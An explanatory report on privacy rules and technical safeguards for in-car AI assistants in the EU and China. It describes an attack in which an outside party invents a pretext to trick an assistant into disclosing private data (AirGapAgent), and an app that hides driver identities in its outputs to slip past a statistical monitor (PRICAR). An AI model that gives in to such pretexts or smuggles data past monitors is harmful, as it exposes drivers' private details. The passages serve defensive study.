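Every new car sold in the EU must now warn drivers who become drowsy or distracted. The General Safety Regulation (2019/2144) phased in these requirements, ending with distraction warnings for all new cars in July 2026. Many cars will meet the distraction requirement with a camera pointed at the driver's face, so the regulation also limits what happens to the data.

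The warning systems must work in a "closed loop". They may not continuously record data or keep more than they need to function. They must delete the data immediately after processing and never make it available to third parties. According to the regulation's introduction, they should also work without biometric information such as facial recognition.

This is one of the strongest protections in the laws discussed here because it does not depend on consent. Unlike General Motors in the United States, a carmaker in Europe would struggle to justify storing the mandatory system's conclusion that a driver was drowsy, and it could not pass that conclusion to an insurer even if the driver agreed. The car could still suggest a break when it detected drowsiness, but it should not send the alert to an AI company's server or save it as a fact about the driver.

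The weakness is that the limit applies only to the warning systems. A carmaker might use the same camera for a separate comfort feature that estimates mood, and argue that only the GDPR and the AI Act govern that feature. Regulators could answer that the carmaker collected the images for the warning system and must keep them in its closed loop. The outcome would depend on how the carmaker had separated the two functions, which an outsider could not easily check.

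### The Data Act and a new route to third parties

Closed-loop data stay in the car, but the EU's Data Act helps people get other data out. Since September 2025, it has given users of connected products a right to the data their use generates. A driver can ask the carmaker for readings such as speed, battery level and fault codes, or have them sent directly to a repair shop, an insurer or an app. Lawmakers wanted to stop manufacturers from keeping this information to themselves, and independent garages may be among those that benefit most.

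The Data Act's right of access covers raw and lightly processed data, along with the information needed to interpret them. It generally excludes conclusions a company has drawn with its own complex software. The Lyon driver could use the Data Act to obtain her braking record, but would have to use the GDPR to see the conclusion "stressed on Wednesdays".

The Data Act also makes it easier to combine data. Cars and smartwatches are both connected products under the Act, so a driver could instruct the carmaker and the watchmaker to send her location and heart-rate data to the same start-up, even one she has never dealt with before. The start-up may use the data only for purposes she has agreed to, and may not profile her unless the service she requested requires it. The limit on profiling offers little protection if that service is a personalised assistant, because it needs a profile of her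 to work.

The act excludes "gatekeepers" from this route. These are companies that the EU has designated as controlling access to important digital markets, including Google, Apple and Amazon. But the exclusion does not stop a carmaker from installing Google's software and giving Google data under a separate contract.

The EDPB advises that insurers receive only a score, but the Data Act lets a driver send them the detailed readings. If the Data Act and the GDPR conflict, the GDPR prevails, so an insurer would still need to show that it required the detail. An insurer could also reserve its best discount for drivers who request the transfer. Drivers could still decline, but they would lose that discount.

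The right to request a car's data could be dangerous when the car is shared. The legal user is often the owner or lessee, who may not be the person driving. An abusive husband could present a request for his wife's trips as a request for his own car's data. Under the act, when the user is not the person the data concern, the company may release personal data only with a valid legal ground under the GDPR. Carmakers therefore have to work out who was driving, and Mercedes and Tesla have already shown that ownership is a poor way to tell.

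### China's rules for cars

China regulates cars more directly. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued provisions on automotive data that took effect on 1 October 2021. They apply to carmakers, parts and software suppliers, dealers, repairers and ride-hailing companies. A month later, the Personal Information Protection Law added privacy rules for all industries.

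Under the four principles in the Chinese provisions, companies should process data inside the car unless they really need to send it out. Data collection should be off at the start of each drive unless the driver chooses another setting. Sensors should have no more range or precision than the function requires, and companies should anonymise or de-identify data where possible. A European carmaker that followed the EDPB's advice would do much of this, but the Chinese default is clearer because it resets with every drive.

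The provisions "advocate" these principles, so they are closer to official advice than to a strict command, and weaker than some summaries suggest. The rules on sensitive data are firmer. A vehicle's movements, along with audio, video and biometric data from the car, count as sensitive personal information. A company must get separate consent to process this data, let the person choose how long the consent lasts, show when it is collecting data, and make it easy to stop the collection. If the person asks for deletion, the company must delete the data within ten working days.

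The Chinese provisions allow companies to collect biometric features, including fingerprints, voiceprints, faces and heart rhythm, only to improve driving safety and only when there is sufficient need. A seat massage chosen from a driver's pulse would be unlikely to meet these conditions, even if the driver wanted it. In Europe, the same feature can be lawful with the driver's explicit consent.

| Data or practice | European Union | China |
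|---|---|---|
| Stored route history | Consent, with a narrow exception for requested services; stricter rules if it reveals health or religion | Sensitive; separate consent |
| Heart rate | Explicit consent if it is health data | Heart rhythm only for driving safety, with sufficient need |
| Inferred stress | GDPR; AI Act notice if it comes from biometric data | No specific rule in the automotive provisions; general privacy law applies |
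| Drowsiness data | Closed loop and immediate deletion for mandatory systems | Collection possible for safety; in-car processing encouraged |
| Default setting | No continuous location collection by default | No collection at the start of each drive, unless the driver changes the setting |

Unlike EU regulators, Chinese regulators want to protect national security as well as drivers. Companies must store "important data" in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. This category includes data on traffic around military sites and personal information about more than 100,000 people, so a popular assistant's data could easily fall within it. These rules keep drivers' data away from foreign companies but do not stop a company in China from building a detailed profile of a driver.

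Some evidence suggests that carmakers follow the rules. In April 2024 the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers and a national cybersecurity centre announced that 76 models from six companies, including BYD, Nio and Tesla, had met four data requirements. Two of these required carmakers to process cabin data in the car and not to collect it by default. The result shows that cars on sale can meet the requirements. It is weaker evidence of general compliance, because the announcement listed models that had passed and did not report how often others failed.

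The clearest example of punishment is the case of Didi, a ride-hailing company. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined it about 8 billion yuan, then roughly $1.2 billion, for breaking China's general data and cybersecurity laws. The regulator said Didi had illegally collected face-recognition data on 107 million passengers, along with 153 million home and work addresses, and had analysed passengers' travel intentions without clearly telling them. An assistant that learns someone's routine poses very similar risks, but the fine was not based on the automotive provisions. Didi had also listed its shares in New York against officials' wishes, so privacy was probably not the only reason the fine was so large. There is no comparably well-known penalty for a carmaker that ignored the no-collection default.

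Chinese drivers also have less protection against data collection by the state. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that more than 200 manufacturers were sending the positions of electric cars in China, and dozens of other readings, to government-backed monitoring centres. Switching off a car's AI assistant would not stop this reporting. Officials said the data helped them improve safety, plan infrastructure and prevent subsidy fraud.

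## Technical safeguards and their limits

European and Chinese regulators both want carmakers to process data inside the car where they can. In-car processing is one of several technical safeguards against data fusion, and each blocks a different part of it. The table below uses the example of an assistant that could use a driver's watch, calendar and route history to suggest a place to stop.

| Safeguard | What enters | What leaves | What it blocks |
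|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | Watch readings, camera images, the spoken request | A result, such as "suggest a break" | Joining the raw data on a company's servers |
| Short retention | Trips and conversations | Nothing, once the time limit passes | Matching records over months to find a routine |
| Separate stores and identifiers | Each data stream, under its own code | Answers to single queries | Joining records by VIN or account |
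| Permission tied to one purpose | A request that names the data and the purpose | Only what that purpose needs | Reusing sleep data for advertising, for example |
| Filter before the language model | Every stored fact that might be relevant | The few facts this reply needs | Combining or repeating unrelated facts |
| Guest mode | A borrower's requests | Nothing to the owner's profile | Filing one person's data under another's name |
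| Deletion across recipients | One request from the driver | An instruction to every company with a copy | Joining new data to old copies |

### Processing in the car

Mercedes-Benz (2026) announced on 23 April that it would put language models from the US company Liquid AI into its North American cars. The models handle speech, language understanding and reasoning on the car's own hardware, and Mercedes-Benz says they will complement its cloud models. Le Fil IA's *Mercedes lance une IA embarquée qui fonctionne même sans réseau* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report, says the rollout has begun with the E-Class and CLE, and that the car passes a question to the cloud when the local model can't answer it. Neither account specifies what data about the driver the car sends with the question.

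A model small enough for a car can handle simple commands well. *Optimizing Small Language Models for In-Vehicle Function-Calling* (Sowti Khiabani, Atif and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Mercedes-Benz team cut a Microsoft model from 3.8 billion to 1.8 billion parameters by removing a quarter of its layers and narrowing the rest. The team then retrained it on general text, followed by about 25,000 invented requests, such as one to warm the seat and change the lighting. The compressed model needed less than two gigabytes of memory and produced 11 tokens (words or parts of words) a second without a special AI chip.

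The smallest version chose exactly the right function and settings for up to 86% of test requests, compared with 75% for the speech system then in production. The comparison may favor the new model if its test requests were as artificial as its training data. Still, a car with such a model could turn up the seat heating without sending anyone a recording. Shrinking the model reduced its general knowledge. Its score on one broad test fell from 39% to 31%, and guessing would score 25%.

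Speed depends heavily on the hardware. In *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025), one small model took 5.6 seconds to produce a function call on a server and more than ten times as long on a small device. AutoTechInsight's *FEV partners with Microsoft on in-car AI using small language models* describes a system that runs on Nvidia's accelerated in-car computers, which should reduce delays but adds hardware. Cloud models can be slow too. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a driving case study, concluded that models that reason at length before answering are too slow for use in cars.

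The best evidence on combining local and cloud models comes from office work. In *Empowering Edge Agents*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants 128 tasks involving files and apps, and marked sensitive details in 100 of them. They measured how much of each task the assistant completed and what share of the marked details reached the cloud model. The local model in the table has nine billion parameters.

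| Arrangement | Task completion | Sensitive details exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 39% | 0% |
| Separate software picks one model for the whole task | 44% | 13% |
| Local model hands over single steps | 53% | 16% |
| Separate software picks a model for each step | 53% | 28% |
| Local model asks the cloud for advice | 60% | 45% |
| Cloud model only | 83% | 87% |

Two of the arrangements completed the same share of the work, but one exposed far more than the other. Huang and colleagues used the strongest local model to represent future devices. With that model, the four mixed arrangements completed between 73% and 77% of the work, while exposure ranged from 13% to 79%. Better local models alone will not protect drivers if carmakers let those models consult the cloud freely.

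The gap between local and cloud models is probably smaller for ordinary car requests than in the study, because the researchers removed tasks that both kinds of model could reliably solve. According to Le Fil IA, Mercedes customers mostly ask about navigation, radio, ventilation and calls.

Local processing also does not stop the car itself from combining data into a detailed profile. A partner with the password or a police officer with extraction equipment may be able to read that profile, so data that stay in the car need a time limit too.

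### Short retention and separate stores

General Motors can keep precise locations for up to three years, which covers about 1,500 commuting trips for someone who drives to work five days a week. A seven-day limit would reduce that to ten trips.

Even if an assistant deletes trip records after seven days, the records it holds can still reveal where a driver lives and works. The limit is better at hiding less frequent habits. If she visits a clinic every third Wednesday, the stored records never include two visits, so no one can find the pattern in them. But the limit also has to cover conclusions drawn from the trips, because a saved note such as "often goes to Harbour Clinic" preserves the sensitive information after the trips are deleted.

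Records are harder to link if they are stored separately and identify the driver by different codes, for example one for the trip log, another for the watch data and a third for her conversations. *PRICAR* (Pesé, Schauer and colleagues) recommends replacing the vehicle identification number with a random code before sharing data with outside companies. Separate storage gives little protection if one company holds all the records and a table matching the codes, because that company can relink them at any time.

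Different codes also do not prevent matches by time and place, which can link a watch log to a car without a common identifier. Preventing those matches requires removing the detail that makes them possible from at least one store. For example, a break-suggestion feature could keep "slept five hours" and discard the times of the driver's walks, which would leave very little in the watch store to compare with the car's stops.

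### Permissions tied to one purpose

An ordinary app permission controls which type of data an app can access, but not what the app does with it. Android Automotive's permissions can be too broad even to separate types of data. Pesé and colleagues counted 92 car permissions in version 10, only eight of them open to third-party apps. They suggest a separate permission for each reading, with the driver's approval required for the riskier ones, to stop apps from working out road speed from engine speed and gear position.

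Additional permission prompts would not stop an app from using an approved reading for something else. With a purpose-bound permission, the software that plans breaks could check whether the driver slept less than six hours and receive only "yes" or "no". The software that chooses advertisements would not have permission to run that check. The University of Michigan-Dearborn thesis *Developing Advanced Privacy Protection Mechanisms for Connected Automotive User Experiences* applies a related idea when data is uploaded, using detailed policies that balance privacy requirements against the usefulness of the data.

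These safeguards work only if the data is used for a purpose much narrower than "personalised suggestions". Even narrow answers reveal more as they accumulate, since a yes or no about someone's sleep every morning for a year is a record of how they slept. The car also can't control what an outside company does with an answer after receiving it.

### PRICAR: bringing the app to the data

PRICAR is a research framework designed to deal with that last problem. One of its developers worked at Ford, which helped fund the project. Normally, an app developer receives a copy of the driver's data and can keep it after she withdraws permission. PRICAR sends the developer's program to the data instead, in these steps:

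1. The developer submits an app to the carmaker's store and explains why it needs each reading. The carmaker can reject it.
2. The app's code goes to an independent cloud company, which runs it in a sealed environment that can connect only to the carmaker's servers.
3. The car replaces the VIN with a code, makes the readings less detailed and sends them to the carmaker, which forwards them to the sealed app.
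4. The app calculates its result and returns it to the carmaker.
5. Software called the Privacy Check looks for signs that the app has hidden something else in its results. The carmaker then releases the results to the developer or holds them back.

The last step matters because a developer could still secretly send out private information. Pesé and colleagues imagine an insurer permitted to calculate a driving score every minute. Its app could also identify the driver and occasionally send that identity in place of a score, scaled to look like one. To detect this, the Privacy Check looks for changes in the statistical pattern of the results.

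To test it, the researchers used one hour of data from a 2016 Ford Explorer. They calculated driving scores and driver identities, and mixed the two in runs of different lengths. The best standard method for finding sudden changes averaged F1 scores of only 0.56 for fixed-length runs and 0.48 for random-length runs. A method based on entropy, a measure of how varied the numbers are, scored above 0.75 for most lengths. Combining the two approaches raised the score above 0.9 in some tests.

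The standard methods worked better on longer runs. An insurer that wants to know whether a second person drives the car might need only one smuggled value, which would be much harder to find. The test also covered only one car, one hour and one kind of cheating.

The best standard methods took only about one second to run on a powerful server. But the researchers did not measure the mobile data or in-car computing that PRICAR would need, or the cost of renting the independent cloud. The carmaker also has to collect a batch of results before checking it, which would cause an awkward delay in a conversation. False alarms are another problem. If the carmaker cuts off an app at the first alarm, apps that follow the rules will stop working, but if it waits for more alarms, some violations will get through.

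PRICAR in its present form could not protect an assistant's replies, because it checks only numbers, and a sentence can hide information in many more ways than a number can. It also relies on the carmaker being trustworthy. All the readings pass through the carmaker's servers, so PRICAR would not have stopped GM from selling them itself.

### Deletion that reaches every copy

If a carmaker sends out copies of a driver's data, it needs a record of who received what. A deletion service could then pass the driver's deletion request to each recipient, collect confirmations and tell her who had not answered. The request should also cover summaries, labels inferred from the data and copies stored in the car.

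Changing a car's identifying codes makes deletion requests harder to carry out, but a driver's phone could keep a private list of the codes her car has used and send them only when she wants something deleted. A company can also encrypt each driver's records with a separate key and delete them by destroying the key, which makes even forgotten backups unreadable. This does not affect copies that a recipient has already decrypted, or a model trained on them. Honda has already sent a deletion request to one of its vendors, but a driver can be sure that a company has no copy of her data only if the company never received it.

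### A filter before the language model, and a mode for guests

A filter between the assistant's memory and the language model removes facts the task does not need. If a driver is running late after a clinic appointment and wants to message her manager, the filter would pass on only the manager's name and her arrival time. The model can't reveal the appointment, even if someone tries to trick it, because it never received that information.

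*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian et al., 2024) tested this arrangement. One model selects the data that suit the task, and a second model, which sees only that selection, talks to the outside party. In the test, the outside party invented a situation that seemed to justify asking for private details. This attack reduced the share of data protected by an ordinary assistant based on Gemini Ultra from 94% to 45%, while the filtered assistant protected 97%. Gemini Ultra is now an old model, but the filter's main advantage does not depend on the model's age, because the second model cannot reveal data it never received.

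The filter may still remove something the message needs, or miss a harmless-looking link such as the booking code in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*. It should therefore replace such codes as well as look for sensitive words. It should also run in the car, because it has to read the whole memory before it can remove anything, and a company hosting it would receive all of that data.

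Guest mode keeps the assistant from mixing two people's data. When a driver's husband borrows her car, the assistant should answer him without using her history and delete his requests when he parks. He would lose some convenience, such as directions to "home". The car may still report its position under the same VIN, and the owner can still see it in the companion app. A record that guest mode was turned on at 11 p.m. also suggests that someone else was driving then. A car could limit this by not recording when people use the mode.

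### Adding noise to location

An assistant rarely needs the car's exact position to find nearby cafés, so it could send a false position close to the real one. Geo-indistinguishability, which Andrés and colleagues proposed in 2013, is a mathematical guarantee about how well the false position hides the real one.

For two places a distance *d* apart, the guarantee is that no reported position can be more than e^(ε*d*) times as likely from one place as from the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection. If ε is 0.01 per metre, the limit for two places 100 metres apart is e¹, or about 2.7, so a single report is weak evidence about which of two neighbouring buildings someone is visiting. For places 500 metres apart, the limit is about 148, so the report can still show clearly which part of town they are in.

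The noise is usually produced with the planar Laplace method, which shifts the reported position by a random distance in a random direction. The chance of landing on any particular spot falls exponentially with its distance from the true position. The mean displacement is 2/ε, which is 200 metres here. About a quarter of reports land within 100 metres of the true position, and about 9% land more than 400 metres away.

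The method fails if the car draws fresh noise each time the driver comes home. The errors point in all directions, so they cancel out when someone averages the reports. A single report has a typical error of √3/ε, or 173 metres, along each map axis. Averaging 100 independent reports divides this by √100, to 17.3 metres. Multiplying by √(π/2) gives the expected distance from the true home, about 22 metres. Reports from a few months of evenings could therefore narrow the search to a handful of houses.

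A better method is to draw the noise once for each regular place and reuse it. Averaging the reports then reveals nothing more, because every report from home is the same. But the false position becomes a stable label for that home, and two companies that both receive it could use it to match their records.

Adding noise to parking locations also gives little protection if the car sends other data about the trip. Michelson and Khandakar, in *IEEE Digital Privacy Model*, cite research showing that differential privacy, the family of methods that includes this one, works less well on correlated data such as location and speed. Someone with the exact speed and steering record could reconstruct the last few streets of the trip and correct the false position.

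### When the car needs the real data

Privacy noise that shifts a car's reported position by 200 metres could send an ambulance to the wrong side of a motorway. Emergency services need the exact location, so no privacy setting should alter it in an emergency call. But a car can keep its position private until it crashes. The European Union has required an emergency system called eCall in new car models since 2018. After a serious crash, it calls the emergency services and sends them the car's position. Before that, it may keep only the last three positions, to show which way the car was travelling. Emergency calls therefore don't justify a carmaker keeping months of location history.

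The need for capable cloud models is harder to avoid, because without them a driver who wants help planning a difficult conversation will probably get a worse answer. The car can still send her question to the cloud without her name, route or pulse, and show on the screen that it is doing so. But if the question itself contains the private facts, a filter can't remove them without making the answer worse.

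Engineers need logs to diagnose faults, and they do not always know in advance which readings will explain one. A braking problem that appears only on cold mornings may take weeks of data to find. The car could keep a detailed log that overwrites itself after a few days, and save a section when a fault occurs. The owner could then send that section to the workshop, with location data removed unless it is relevant to the fault. Some slow or rare faults would take longer to find this way. For a suspected safety defect across thousands of cars, collecting more data may be reasonable if the collection is temporary and clearly announced.

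Michelson and Khandakar describe a tension between privacy on one side and safety, convenience and business interests on the other. Those three should not count equally against privacy. Sharing a car's location in an emergency can save a life, and the car needs to send it only once. A business interest in better customer profiles does not justify the same access.

### A stress-aware route that keeps mood in the car

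Suppose a carmaker wants its assistant to offer a quieter route when a driver seems stressed. The design below combines several of the safeguards, but no carmaker has announced it and nobody has tested it.

1. The driver turns the feature on while parked. Her watch sends her heart rate directly to the car by Bluetooth.
2. Software in the car compares the reading with her usual pulse, which it stores in encrypted form and uses for nothing else. The result is a single value: offer a quieter route, or don't.
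3. On every trip, the car asks an online map service for three routes: the fastest, one with few junctions and one that avoids motorways. It sends the same request whether or not she seems stressed, under a code that changes each time.
4. The car chooses which route to recommend. The screen might show "A quieter route takes four minutes longer", without giving a reason that passengers could read.
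5. If she asks something the local model can't answer, the filter sends the cloud her question and a rough position, but not her pulse or the result from step 2.
6. When she parks, the car deletes the readings and the result. Her usual pulse stays until she turns the feature off, and guest mode ignores it.

The third step is the most important. If the car requested quiet routes only when its software detected stress, the map provider could infer the driver's mood without receiving any heart-rate data. Researchers could test for this leak by feeding the car calm and stressed readings on otherwise identical trips and comparing its network traffic. The requests should have the same size, timing and network destination in both cases, which outsiders can check even when they can't read the contents.

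Watches are poor at measuring how stressed people feel, so many of the suggestions would be wrong. Here, a wrong suggestion only makes the driver glance at the screen, and no label is saved to her account.

The map service still receives the start and end of each trip, and a changing code can't disguise a home address. Her choice of road can also reveal something about her mood. The invented detector described earlier raised 135 stress alerts in 1,000 trips, 40 of them correct. Suppose she accepts the quieter route on half of the trips with an alert, and chooses it herself on one in 20 of the others. She would then take it on about 111 trips, and the car would have raised an alert on 61% of those. She would actually have been distressed on about 19%, compared with 5% of all trips. Anyone who can follow her car and knows these rates can therefore infer a good deal about the car's guess and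 rather less about how she felt. Offering the quieter road at random on some other days would make these inferences less reliable, but would also waste her time.

The car can't protect what a driver tells a cloud assistant about her day. It also doesn't control her watch, whose maker may already hold on its own servers the same heart-rate readings that the car receives.
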